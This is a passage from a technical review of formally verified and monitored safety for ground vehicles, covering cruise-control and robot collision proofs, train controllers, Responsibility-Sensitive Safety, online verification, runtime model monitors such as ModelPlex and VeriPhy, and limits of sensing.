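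A stopped car isn't safe if it is on a level crossing, in a smoke-filled tunnel or across a junction. Its plan would have to continue to a hard shoulder or a side street, which would require the proof about steering through traffic that stopping was supposed to avoid. A car also needs grip to stay at rest. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, it slides down any slope steeper than 10%, even with its brakes locked.

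Yu and Scheidegger consider a controlled stop appropriate after a critical failure, when the vehicle cannot continue. In routine operation, they think it may be better to steer back on course and keep moving. A fallback that stops the vehicle in every critical state would probably suit a car park but stop too readily on a motorway.

### Warehouses, mines and railways

Slower or closed sites restore some of the aircraft assumptions. In a warehouse, a robot moving at 2 m/s that reacts in 0.2 s and brakes at 2 m/s² stops in 1.4 m and 1.2 s. A person can cover 2.4 m in that time, so the robot would still stop for anyone close by, but the stop takes only seconds and a rear-end collision is unlikely. An engineer can measure the grip of the indoor floor in advance. The operator can also route all the robots centrally, which removes the need for worst-case assumptions about how they will move around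 each other. However, the gaps between shelves are still small, and a tall load may tip over at a deceleration that the wheels could easily provide.

Grip is worse in a mine than on a public road, but traffic is easier to control. A truck at 10 m/s that reacts in 1 s and brakes at 2 m/s² on loose gravel needs 35 m to stop. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity cancels about half of that braking and the distance rises to 60 m. But the mine's operator can control who enters, require every vehicle to broadcast its position, as an aircraft's transponder does, and keep vehicles a hundred metres apart. With that spacing, checking for collisions once per second is enough, because the truck travels only 10 m between checks. Stopping is usually harmless unless the truck blocks the only road out.

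Trains are often faster than cars, but their geometry is close to that of the car and the wall. A train can't steer, so it can only brake, and its braking is closer to the ice row of the table than to the dry one. Braking at 1 m/s² from 20 m/s, it needs 200 m to stop. Signals keep other trains much further away than that, so the separation is more like an aircraft's than a car's. But a train can't stop for someone who steps onto a crossing just ahead of it, so a proof about trains has to assume that barriers keep people off the track.

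## What has been proved about ground vehicles directly, and is any of it in use?

Logicians were already proving theorems about cars and trains when APL began its work on aircraft. Most of these proofs add other traffic to the example of the car and the wall. Passenger trains have run on formally verified software since 1998. Carmakers use some of the same formulas on public roads, but nobody appears to have published a machine-checked proof of collision avoidance for a car on sale.

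### Cruise control for any number of cars

Adaptive cruise control automatically brakes and accelerates to keep a car at a distance from the one ahead. Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011) proved in *Adaptive Cruise Control* that a version of this system prevents every collision on a straight motorway with any number of cars and lanes.

The proof begins with two cars, a follower and a leader. Brakes differ, so the model lets every car brake in an emergency at any rate between b and B. The worst case is a follower with the weakest brakes behind a leader with the strongest. If both brake now, the follower is safe only if the gap is larger than the difference between their stopping distances,

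v_f²/(2b) − v_l²/(2B),

where v_f and v_l are the speeds of the follower and the leader. If both drive at 20 m/s, b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s², that is 50 − 25 = 25 m. This condition is the invariant of the proof.

The follower may take up to ε seconds to notice that the leader is braking, and it may be accelerating at up to A during that time. The controller can therefore choose its acceleration freely only if the gap exceeds

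v_f²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) − v_l²/(2B).

This is the formula for the car and the wall, minus the leader's stopping distance. With a delay of 1 s and an acceleration of 2 m/s², it comes to 56.5 m. Between 25 and 56.5 m, the model permits only braking at b or harder.

A safety argument for two cars can fail for a long line of them, because each car reacts to the one in front and the delays may add up until a car near the back crashes. Loos and colleagues rule this out by proving that every car is safely behind all the cars ahead of it. If car 1 stops short of car 2 even in the worst case, and car 2 likewise stops short of car 3, then car 1 also stops short of car 3, because a car never stops in a shorter distance with the weakest brakes than with the strongest. This part of the proof uses only the two-car result and none of the equations of motion, so an engineer who changes the cruise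 controller has to redo only the two-car proof.

Lane changes cause a different problem. If two cars move into a lane at the same moment, one just ahead of a third car and one just behind it, the third car may receive simultaneous requests to slow down and speed up. Loos and colleagues model a lane change as a car that appears in the new lane and later disappears from the old one, so it occupies both for a while. The car may appear in the new lane only if it is safely behind the car in front and safely ahead of the car behind.

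With the numbers above, a merging car needs 25 m on each side, so the gap has to be at least 50 m plus the length of the car. Cars driving 2 s apart at 20 m/s leave only about 35 m between bumpers, so no car could merge between them. Even in a gap that is just long enough, the merging car and the one behind it would immediately have to brake at 4 m/s² or harder, because each would be less than 56.5 m from the car ahead. The theorem establishes that the cars are safe, but not that traffic would flow well.

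The model also assumes that accelerations take effect instantly and that every car receives accurate data within the delay. Curved lanes and inaccurate sensors were left for future work. The theorem holds only if every car follows the rules, so it does not apply if even one human driver tailgates.

*Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers* (Loos, Witmer and colleagues, 2013) studies how delays in radio communication between cars affect efficiency. A longer timeout makes an update more likely to arrive in time, but it lowers the acceleration that the proof allows. *Stop and Go Adaptive Cruise Control* addresses the gap between a proof and a usable design. It proves a simple abstract controller safe in KeYmaera, then shows that a more detailed controller for stop-and-go traffic preserves that safety. The detailed controller also runs in Simulink, a common engineering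 simulation tool.

### Robots, and who is to blame

Cars on a motorway all move in the same direction, but a robot in a corridor may meet obstacles coming from any direction, and an obstacle that tries to hit the robot can do so. Mitsch and colleagues therefore defined several kinds of safety, which differ in how much responsibility they give the robot.

Passive safety rules out collisions while the robot is moving, and passive friendly safety also leaves others room to avoid the robot. Static safety means only that the robot never hits a stationary obstacle.

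Passive friendly safety needs the largest distance. Let v be the robot's speed, b its braking, A its acceleration and ε the longest time between checks. Let V be the highest speed of anything else, b_o the weakest braking of anything else and τ its longest reaction time. The robot may accelerate only if every obstacle is further away than

v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V)) + V²/(2b_o) + τV.

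The last two terms are the distance the other party needs to react and stop. Dropping them gives the condition for passive safety. Setting V to zero as well gives the condition for static safety, which is the same formula as for the car and the wall.

The table uses a warehouse robot that moves at 2 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s², accelerates at 1 m/s² and checks every 0.1 s. Other vehicles move at up to 1.5 m/s, react within 0.5 s and brake at 1.5 m/s² or more.

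| Kind of safety | What the robot has to assume about others | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Static | They never move | 1.3 m |
| Passive | A maximum speed | 3.0 m |
| Passive friendly | A maximum speed, a minimum braking rate and a maximum reaction time | 4.5 m |

The proof has to cover every curve the robot could drive along. Mitsch and colleagues prove, without solving the equations for each curve, that however the robot steers, it stays inside a square centered on its starting point whose half-width is the distance driven. Each obstacle stays inside a similar square of its own. If the robot's square is still separate from every obstacle's square when the robot has stopped, the robot has not hit any of them.

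This makes the proof short but the robot cautious. An obstacle diagonally ahead may have to be about 40% further away than the table shows, because the distance is measured along the two axes of the map. The condition also ignores direction, so a robot with a person close behind it is not allowed to speed away. Mitsch and colleagues added a fourth definition, passive orientation safety, for this reason. Under this definition, a robot that can't see behind itself is responsible only for what it can see, provided it can stop within the area it has already observed.

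Passive friendly safety also needs a different kind of theorem. The robot's part must hold in every possible run of the program, but the theorem only has to show that there is one run in which the other party stops in time. If the other party has room to stop but drives on, Mitsch and colleagues consider it to blame.

A robot that never moves satisfies all of these definitions, so the team also proved that a robot obeying the rules can reach a waypoint and get through an intersection. Further proofs allow for errors in the sensors and motors. The controllers they cover include the dynamic window algorithm, a common method that considers only speeds and turn rates from which the robot can stop in time. Another group had already verified in the proof assistant Isabelle that a C program implements this algorithm correctly, but had reasoned about the robot's motion only on paper. Nobody has joined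 the two results into a single proof that covers both the code and the motion.

These proofs guarantee nothing about a real system that doesn't fit the model, as Mitsch (2018) notes in *The KeYmaera X Theorem Prover*.

### Trains

A train that follows the European Train Control System receives a movement authority by radio, which is permission to travel up to a given point. In 2009, Platzer and Jan-David Quesel proved in KeYmaera that a controller modelled on this system never lets a train pass that point. The controller uses the same car-and-wall formula to decide when to brake, with the end of the authority as the wall. A train at 20 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s², accelerates at 0.5 m/s² and checks every second has to start braking about 230 m before the end of its authority.

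Constant braking is a poor assumption for a long freight train, because its air brakes take time to build up pressure and a downhill slope reduces its deceleration. In 2022, Aditi Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer proved controllers safe under the US Federal Railroad Administration's model of train motion, which includes slopes, curves and the gradual response of the brakes.

These are proofs about models, and no railway is known to run the resulting controllers. Railways do use another kind of proof, which shows that a program does what its specification requires. Line 14 of the Paris Métro has carried passengers without drivers since 1998, and its engineers developed the safety-critical software with the B method. They wrote a precise specification, refined it in steps into a program, and proved each step correct. Whether a wet rail gives enough grip to stop the train in the specified distance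 still has to be measured, as grip does for every other vehicle here.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Unlike a railway, a public road has no operator who controls the other drivers. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model of what a self-driving car may assume about those drivers. RSS contains the rules that Strauss and Mitsch later formalised.

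RSS defines a safe distance ahead and a safe distance to the side. A situation is dangerous when the actual gaps in both directions are shorter than these. The car then has to respond properly, which usually means braking at no less than a fixed rate after a short response time. RSS also has rules about right of way and hidden pedestrians, and it requires a car to avoid a crash that someone else is causing if it can do so without causing another. A proof by induction shows that a car that starts at a safe distance and always responds properly does not cause a collision, as long as others stay within reasonable limits.

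For a car following another at speed v_r, with the car in front at speed v_f, the safe distance is

v_r·ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max).

Here ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, b_min is its minimum braking afterwards, and b_max is the front car's maximum braking. For example, if both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 m during the response time and reaches 22 m/s. It then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 m to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 m. The safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m.

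The RSS distance is the same one that Loos and colleagues required, as multiplying out the two formulas shows. RSS is new in using the formula to define blame.

Some critics object that blame is the wrong target, because a car that was not at fault may still have killed someone, and passengers would rather not crash at all. Defenders reply that no car can guarantee more, because it can't stop others from driving into it. This seems right, but it means the theorem guarantees less than it may appear to. How much protection passengers get depends on how often others cause crashes that a better driver in the passengers' car would have avoided. Only the rule about avoiding other people's crashes covers these, not the distance formula.

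Pek and Althoff raise two more objections to RSS in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. RSS assumes that other drivers follow common-sense rules, which they may not do, and it lacks a formal specification against which a computer could check a planned path. Strauss and Mitsch's formalisation partly addresses the second objection. The first applies to any proof about traffic, including Pek and Althoff's own, which assumes that other drivers obey the law.

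Choosing the limits is a more practical problem, because the safe distance depends heavily on them. The table shows the safe distance for the two cars at 20 m/s as one limit changes at a time.

| Change | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| Original limits | 56.5 m |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| Response time of 0.5 s | 40.4 m |
| Front car brakes at no more than 4 m/s² | 31.5 m |
| Rear car can also brake at 8 m/s² | 26.3 m |
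| Front car hits something solid and stops at once | 81.5 m |

Mobileye can reply that somebody has to choose these numbers, and that RSS states them openly so a regulator can see and dispute them. That is an advantage over a planner whose margins come out of a cost function, but it doesn't settle what the numbers should be. The last row is a crash that drivers do encounter. If the front car runs into a stationary lorry and the rear car is 56.5 m behind, accelerating during its response time, the rear car hits the wreck at about 14 m/s. But nobody can stay 82 m behind every car in a city, because other drivers would fill the gap.

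### Checking each plan against every legal future

RSS gives a car general rules to follow. Pek and Althoff instead use online verification, which checks every plan during the drive. A planner of any kind proposes a path, and the software computes the whole area that each other road user could legally occupy at each moment over the next few seconds. The path is safe if it stays clear of all these areas and ends in a safe state.

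Most paths fail this test over several seconds because the areas grow quickly, but the first part of a path is usually safe. Pek and Althoff's method finds the last moment at which the car could still escape and attaches a fail-safe trajectory there, such as braking to a stop or swerving into a free lane. The car may drive the first part of the path only if the fail-safe trajectory also passes the test. By the time the car gets near that moment, the software has normally verified a new path with its own fail-safe trajectory. If it hasn't, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory it already has.

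Pek and Althoff's safety argument uses the same induction as APL's controller for ACAS X, starting from a stationary car. APL tested a few fixed plans with a formula, whereas Pek and Althoff calculate a new escape each time by solving an optimisation problem. Their argument is on paper, and no proof assistant has checked it.

The escape has to end in a state that remains safe indefinitely, such as a safe distance behind the next car. Comparing the two cars' stopping points doesn't always give that distance. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the front car brakes at 4 m/s², and the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² after a 1 s delay. The rear car stops in 45 m and the front car in 50 m, so by that comparison they could drive bumper to bumper. But the rear car would hit the front car during the delay. It needs a gap of 4 m, which Pek and Althoff's separate formula for stronger rear brakes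 gives.

They tested the system in 127 experiments on a BMW 7 Series, and the car avoided a collision in every one. In one experiment, they replaced the planner with a malicious version that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. The car accelerated towards a foam dummy vehicle at about 10 m/s, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped it just in front of the dummy. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder with a sideways acceleration of 4.1 m/s². In a third, it swerved around a foam pedestrian.

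This is good evidence that the escapes are drivable and that the method works with an untrusted planner. It is weaker evidence about ordinary traffic, since the team designed the scenarios and simulated the movements of the other road users. The software also made the optimistic assumption that a pedestrian accelerates at no more than 0.6 m/s². At that rate, someone standing 2 m from the car's path would need at least 2.6 s to reach it, but a person stepping off the kerb reaches walking speed in about a second.

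To see how often the system would intervene in practice, Pek and Althoff had a human drive a 17 km route through and around Munich four times, and checked the driver's inputs afterwards. On the drive with the most interventions, which is the one they report, 101 of 6,157 checks failed (1.64%). They examined each failure by hand and judged 47 of them justified. In 26 of these, the driver was too close to the car in front. The other 54 were unnecessary, 33 of them because the software didn't know who had right of way.

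In another 14 cases, the optimisation software failed to find an escape that existed. This is inconvenient but not dangerous, because the car falls back on the last verified plan. The longest unnecessary intervention lasted 1.75 s and would have slowed the car by about 30%. Pek and Althoff are a little optimistic in thinking that passengers would hardly notice that.

The guarantee also does not cover every collision from behind. When the car stays in its lane, the check leaves out vehicles following it, because the law requires them to keep their distance. This makes the guarantee closer to passive safety than to passive friendly safety. Pek and Althoff acknowledge this when they write that after a collision they could show that another road user had broken the rules.

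### Worst-case control on a real car

Leung and Schmerling's group at Stanford, discussed in the last section for its trouble with slow steering, calculated the worst case in advance instead. Earlier controllers of this type switched to the single best avoidance manoeuvre when danger was close. In *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks*, Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2018) noted that several commands are usually safe at that point. Their controller therefore works like a safety filter, picking the safe command that follows the planner's path most closely.

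In the test, the car had to swap lanes with another car in limited time and distance, as on a motorway slip road. For safety, the other car was first a virtual one that a person steered with a joystick, and then a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car with a mast tall enough for the laser sensors to detect. When the other car swerved across, a controller without the safety constraint didn't react, and a switching controller sent the test car far out of its lane. The new controller swerved and braked only as much as it had to.

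The slow steering still broke the strict guarantee in every test, and Leung and colleagues concluded that absolute safety on a crowded road may not be realistic. They suggest penalizing states inside the unsafe region according to the severity of the collision, so that the car would choose a glancing collision over a head-on one. Similarly, when no plan is safe, APL's controller picks the largest separation available.

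### Fallback layers without a proof

Several companies have built the same architecture without proving anything about it. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes one from Level 5, a self-driving division that Toyota had bought. A neural network trained on 300 hours of human driving in California proposes a path. A rule-based layer then checks whether the car can drive the path, whether the path is legal, and whether the car would hit anything. If a check fails, the layer generates several simple alternatives, such as keeping a distance or making an emergency stop, and selects the one closest to the network's path that passes the checks.

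In simulation, the layer reduced collisions from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles. It did almost as well with a network trained on far less data, which supports the case for the simplex architecture. But with the layer, the car fell well behind the recorded human driver 29.5% more often. On more than 150 miles of public roads in San Francisco, the layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time.

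Those road miles are weak evidence about collisions, because safety drivers supervised the car and even 150 miles without a collision would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 20 collisions per 1,000 miles, four times the simulated rate.

Vitelli and colleagues' layer differs from Pek and Althoff's mainly in checking the car's path against one predicted path for each road user instead of every legal movement. It therefore has no safeguard if a prediction is wrong. In one simulated failure, an oncoming vehicle suddenly departed from its predicted speed while the car was close to the centre line, and the fallback path left too little room. Checking against every legal movement would have allowed for a change of speed within the limits, but it would also have made the car more cautious when the oncoming vehicle moved as predicted.

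### What cars and robotaxis use now

The commercial systems described publicly in 2025 and 2026 resemble Vitelli and colleagues' layer more closely than a formally verified controller. In January 2026, NVIDIA described its driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA as a learned model that does most of the driving, running in parallel with a conventional system that provides safety checks. This is the simplex architecture in a production car, though NVIDIA has not published a proof of the conventional system. Waymo, which operates robotaxis in several US cities, wrote in December 2025 that a separate onboard layer checks the paths its learned model generates.

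RSS is the clearest case of a proved rule in commercial use. Mobileye says it builds RSS into the driving policy of its automated systems, one of which drives Volkswagen's ID. Buzz robotaxi. The proof covers the rule but not the software that implements it or the cameras that measure the distance.

Waymo's public case for safety is statistical. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers and found that the driverless cars had far fewer crashes that caused injuries. Such evidence covers everything a proof leaves out, including sensors, software bugs and other people's mistakes. But it is weak for the rarest events, such as fatal crashes. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have fewer than one in 56.7 million.

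### What the standards and regulations require

IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, grew out of the discussion of RSS. It lists the assumptions that a safety model for automated driving has to make about other road users in common situations, such as how hard a car in front may brake. It doesn't set values for these assumptions, so a developer who uses 8 m/s² and one who uses 6 m/s² can both comply. The developer or the regulator has to choose the values, which is the hardest question in the RSS debate. The standard doesn't require a proof that the model is safe under those assumptions.

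UN Regulation 157, which many countries outside the United States apply to automated lane-keeping systems, does set numbers. At 60 km/h, the car has to stay at least 26.7 m behind the one in front, a time gap of 1.6 s. RSS with the limits used above would require about 44 m. The regulation also defines which cut-ins the car has to survive. If another car enters the lane at a speed v lower, the automated car has to avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is more than

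v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s.

Multiplied by v, this is the distance needed to lose the speed difference by braking at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 s, so the car-and-wall formula has become law in a limited way. Manufacturers show compliance through audits, simulation, and track and road tests, and don't need a mathematical proof. A broader UN regulation for automated driving, due for a vote in June 2026, was drafted around a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. That evidence could include a theorem but doesn't have to.

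National rules are no stricter on this point. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for automated vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The US government doesn't approve automated cars before they go on sale, but it requires companies to report certain crashes.

Software standards come closest to requiring proofs. ISO 26262, which covers the safety of electronics in cars, recommends formal verification at its two strictest levels but allows other methods. EN 50128, long the European standard for railway software, "highly recommends" formal methods for the most critical functions but also accepts alternatives. The stronger wording may help explain why proved software reached the railways first, but the railways' closed track probably mattered more.

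## How can a vehicle tell that the proof no longer applies?

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that a safety proof covers a physical vehicle only to the extent that the proof's model is adequate. The vehicle therefore needs a way to detect when the model no longer fits. APL's controller gets an indirect sign when a plan that passed its test a second ago now fails it. Logicians at Carnegie Mellon University developed a more direct method, ModelPlex, which compares each step of the vehicle's motion with the steps the model allows.

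### Comparing each step with the model

Monitoring the safety condition itself, such as a gap of at least 1 ft to every other car, can reveal a problem too late, because a collision may be inevitable by the time the gap is shorter than that. Ordinary software can halt and report an error, but a car cannot go back in time and try something else, as Mitsch and Platzer (2018) point out in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*. Waiting for the invariant to fail is also too late, because once the margin 2bd − v² is negative, the braking used in the proof can't stop the car before the wall.

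*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) monitors the assumptions of the proof. The vehicle records its state at every check, and the software tests whether any run of the model leads from the previous state to the current one. If one does, the proof covers that step.

Mitsch and Platzer derive the test with the proof assistant KeYmaera X. They use it to try to prove that some run of the model leads from an arbitrary earlier state to an arbitrary later one. This is false in general, so the proof can't succeed, but the attempt removes the loops and differential equations step by step. All of this slow reasoning happens in advance, and it leaves a formula of plain arithmetic that the vehicle evaluates with its own measurements. They generated such formulas for models of cruise control, the European train controller and a ground robot.

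ModelPlex produces three kinds of check:

- A controller monitor tests each command before it reaches the brakes or motors and replaces it if the proved controller could not have issued it. APL's fallback does much the same job.
- A model monitor tests the motion that followed.
- A prediction monitor tests in advance whether the vehicle would still be safe at the next check if its motion departed from the model by up to a stated amount.

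### One check on a braking robot

Suppose a robot is 1 m from a wall and moving at 2 m/s. Its model assumes that the brakes decelerate it at a constant rate of at least 2 m/s² between checks. It needs exactly 1 m to stop, so it has to brake now. Let v and d be its speed and distance at one check, and v⁺ and d⁺ the values t seconds later. The model can explain the step if

v⁺ ≤ v − 2t and d − d⁺ = t(v + v⁺)/2.

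The first condition tests the brakes, and the second tests whether the wall has stayed still. If it has, the gap should shrink by the robot's average speed multiplied by the time. After 0.1 s, a robot whose brakes only just meet the assumption is moving at 1.8 m/s and is 19 cm closer to the wall.

If the floor is wet and the robot decelerates at only 1.2 m/s², it is still moving at 1.88 m/s after 0.1 s, so the first condition fails. The gap has shrunk by 19.4 cm, which satisfies the second condition, so the problem is with the brakes or the floor. If the brakes work but the obstacle is a person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, the gap shrinks by 34 cm in the same time, and only the second condition fails.

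Real measurements contain errors, so a check for exact equality would almost always fail. Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 version instead tests whether some true values within the sensor's error would fit the model. If each speed reading may be wrong by up to 0.05 m/s, a first reading of 2.00 could mean a true speed of 2.05. The true speed could then be 1.85 after 0.1 s, and the sensor could show a reading as high as 1.90, so the slipping robot's reading of 1.88 passes.

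The robot also passes every later check if each one uses only the last two readings, because a check requires a drop of only 0.1 m/s between readings and this robot loses 0.12. Mitsch and Platzer solve this by keeping a range of possible true speeds from one check to the next. After the first step, only speeds from 1.83 to 1.85 m/s fit both the model and the readings. After the second, the model allows at most 1.65 m/s, but a reading of 1.76 means the true speed is at least 1.71. No speed fits both, so the check fails 0.2 s after the robot started to slip.

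### What a failed check still guarantees

A failed controller check is harmless because the bad command has not yet reached the motors. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a suitable fallback command then keeps the invariant true.

A model check fails only after the vehicle has moved in a way the model didn't predict. Their theorem for this case covers a fallback that takes over the moment the deviation begins, which a check made afterwards can't ensure. On the wet floor, the robot needs 1.67 m to stop from 2 m/s but has only 1 m, so it hits the wall at about 1.3 m/s whether or not a monitor detects the slip.

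The prediction monitor can help because it acts before the robot moves. If the engineers allow for braking as weak as 1.2 m/s² for one 0.1 s interval, the robot has to brake when it is about 1.08 m from the wall. The invariant then still holds when the slip shows up in the next reading. According to Mitsch and Platzer, any system that fails a model check is still safe at that moment if it passed the previous prediction check.

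But the 8 cm is enough only if the slip ends. If the floor is wet all the way to the wall, the fallback can brake no harder than the primary controller, and the robot would have needed the full 1.67 m from the start. To ensure that distance, engineers would have to prove the fallback safe for the weaker braking. Mitsch and Platzer state that no monitor can guarantee safety if the real motion can deviate from the model without limit.

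A false assumption can also go unnoticed for a long time. A cruising car moves almost identically on ice and on dry asphalt, so it passes every check until the emergency stop, when there is no distance to spare. The method is better suited to gradual problems that show up in routine driving, such as worn brakes. Frequent failed checks also help engineers during development, since they suggest that the model needs revising.

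### From the proof to machine code

APL extracted parts of its aircraft controller from Coq, so the proof did not cover the extraction, the compiler or the rounding of numbers. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) closes most of these gaps for models proved in KeYmaera X. It takes a proved model and an untrusted controller and generates a program, called a sandbox, that applies ModelPlex checks to the controller's commands and the resulting motion.

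Their example is a robot in a corridor that can drive at any speed up to V or stop instantly, and that checks its distance d at least every ε seconds. The controller check allows a new speed v⁺ if

(d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) or v⁺ = 0.

With a top speed of 25 cm/s and a check every 0.22 s, the robot may drive only if it is at least 5.5 cm from the obstacle. The check on the motion, t⁺ seconds after the last decision, is

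0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε and d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺).

The robot must still have room to continue at its present speed until the interval ends.

To allow for rounding, the sandbox stores each quantity as a lower and an upper bound, in 32-bit whole numbers. If the bounds on the distance are 5.4 and 5.6 cm, the test "is it at least 5.5 cm?" returns "unknown", and the sandbox uses the fallback. Bohrer and colleagues proved in Isabelle that whenever a test returns "true" in this arithmetic, it also holds for the real numbers. They then compiled the sandbox to machine code with CakeML, a compiler with its own machine-checked proof.

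The guarantee still relies on the proof assistants' core programs, a handwritten parser, and the solver that settles the arithmetic. It also requires that the untrusted controller not overwrite the sandbox's memory, and that the code that reads the sensors and drives the motors work correctly. The proof assumes that the measured distance is right.

### Tests on a small robot

Bohrer and colleagues ran the sandbox on a GoPiGo3, an inexpensive robot built around a Raspberry Pi. It started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove straight at it at 10 to 25 cm/s. One controller behaved well, and another was deliberately faulty and jumped to full speed near the obstacle. The sandbox overrode the faulty controller, with the fallback taking over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle and the robot stopping about 2.6 cm from it. The robot also stopped before reaching an obstacle that moved towards it, and followed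 one that moved away.

The tests show that the checks run fast enough on cheap hardware and don't stop the robot too early to be useful. They give little evidence of how often a check fails unnecessarily, since the team doesn't report the number of false alarms. The model also assumes that the robot stops instantly, but it needs about 2.5 cm to stop from full speed. Bohrer and colleagues subtracted this from the measured distance, which works for a slow robot. A car at 15 m/s needs tens of metres to stop, so its model has to include braking. VeriPhy also generated a sandbox for a model with acceleration, but the robot tests used the simpler one.

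The check on the motion is deliberately loose, because an exact one would react to every small sensor error, but this makes some warnings late. Suppose a robot is driving at 25 cm/s, 40 cm from an obstacle that is approaching at 1 m/s. After 0.2 s they are 15 cm apart. The obstacle's motion violates the model, which assumes that obstacles stand still, but the step passes because the formula requires a gap of only 0.5 cm. The controller check also allows the robot to keep driving at 15 cm, and they collide before the next check. A stricter check would have raised the alarm at 15 cm, and the robot could at least have stopped before the impact.

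In the simulations with hostile obstacles or large disturbances, the sandbox detected departures from the model and the fallback avoided a collision each time, though no theorem guaranteed this. According to the project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, the group followed VeriPhy with a 2019 paper on ground robots that drive between waypoints. The group later rebuilt the method on hybrid games to make it more robust and cover more kinds of model.

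### Objects that send no signal

All these checks take the list of obstacles as given. For ACAS X this is mostly reasonable, because another aircraft's transponder answers the ownship's interrogations even from inside a cloud. Pedestrians and fallen branches send no signal, so a car has to find them in camera images or reflections of its own laser or radar signals.

An error in a measured distance is fairly easy to include in a proof. If a robot's sensor may be wrong by 3 cm, the robot has to stop 3 cm earlier. No such margin covers an object that the sensors miss altogether. The fallback's predicate compares the car with each object on a list it shares with the planner. If a pedestrian is missing from that list, every plan that avoids the listed objects passes, and the car can hit the pedestrian even though the fallback is working correctly. The controller monitor accepts the planner's command,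 and the model monitor detects no fault in the motion.

Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 proofs assume that sensor error stays within a known bound and that other software detects faults and removes outliers. The GoPiGo3's distance sensor detects an obstacle only about 94% of the time. If misses were independent, the sensor would miss an obstacle on three readings in a row about once in 4,600 tries, but a sensor that misses a dark surface once will probably miss it again.

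VeriPhy's loose check on the motion doesn't catch a sensor losing the obstacle either. If the reading jumps from 10 cm to 200 cm, the formula still holds because it only sets a minimum distance. Sudden jumps in the estimated range also undermined APL's aircraft controller in its noisy simulations. A check that set a maximum speed at which an obstacle can move away would catch the jump, but not an obstacle that the sensor never saw.

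Parked vehicles cause a related problem, because even a perfect sensor can't see through a van. The cautious approach is to assume that someone is standing just out of sight. Suppose this person could step out 1.5 m from the car's path and walk towards it at 2 m/s, reaching it in 0.75 s. A car that reacts in 0.2 s and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop in that time only if it is travelling at about 3.9 m/s (14 km/h) or less. It would have to pass every parked van this slowly, even when nobody is there.

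### Robots with blind spots

A safety argument is possible with very poor sensors if the obstacles are regular enough. In *Collision Avoidance for Mobile Robots with Limited Sensing*, Phan, Yang and colleagues consider a robot with eight distance sensors, each covering 5 degrees to a range of 80 cm. The gaps between them are 40 degrees wide, so the sensors cover only a ninth of the directions around the robot.

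In one simplex design, the fallback controller just brakes. At each check, the software works out the area the robot could reach before the next check and while braking afterwards. It also works out the area where the nearest part of an obstacle could be, given the sensor readings. If the two areas overlap, the robot stops.

The second area depends on geometry. A sharp, thin object could fit entirely inside a gap, but a blunt corner with long sides could not come close to the robot without one of its sides crossing a neighbouring sensor's beam. Given a reading on each side of a gap, the possible positions of a corner of at least a given angle lie inside a circle that the software can calculate. The argument requires that:

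- obstacles have flat faces and straight edges
- every corner is wider than a known angle, which must itself be wider than a gap plus the two beams beside it (50 degrees for this robot)
- every edge is longer than a known minimum
- two neighbouring sensors that both detect something are detecting the same obstacle.

With the robot's top speed of 0.715 m/s and a check every 0.1 s, the area to keep clear is a disc with a radius of 8 cm. For corners of at least 70 degrees, the formulas require edges of at least 26 cm. Racks and pallets in a warehouse would usually satisfy this, but a table leg or a person's ankle would not. The 8 cm radius assumes braking at 30 m/s², about three times gravity, which is more than ordinary wheels can achieve. With braking at 5 m/s², the radius grows to 12 cm and the shortest permitted edge to about 40 cm.

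Moving obstacles make the guarantee much harder to achieve. If something may approach at 1.5 m/s, the disc grows to 27 cm even with the very strong brakes, and the shortest permitted edge becomes 88 cm. The sensors would have to detect obstacles 88 cm away but reach only 80 cm, so this robot could not have the guarantee.

Phan and colleagues proved their results on paper and tested the robot only in simulation. In tests with the circular disc, the robot stopped just before the obstacle entered the disc, so the rule was not much more cautious than necessary. A more detailed calculation of where the robot could go let it pass an obstacle that had made it stop under the simpler rule. Unlike the proofs for robots that can see in every direction, theirs accounts for what the sensors miss, but it requires assumptions about the shape of everything in the room.

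### Checking a neural detector against laser geometry

A car can't control what shapes of object it meets on the road, and it usually relies on neural networks to detect them. Engineers can't fully verify what such a network will miss. Researchers working on cars therefore developed Perception Simplex, which runs a simpler detector beside the network, much as simplex runs a simpler controller beside the complex one. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues adapted it for air taxis landing vertically among obstacles, the reverse of APL's transfer of its fallback from aircraft to a car.

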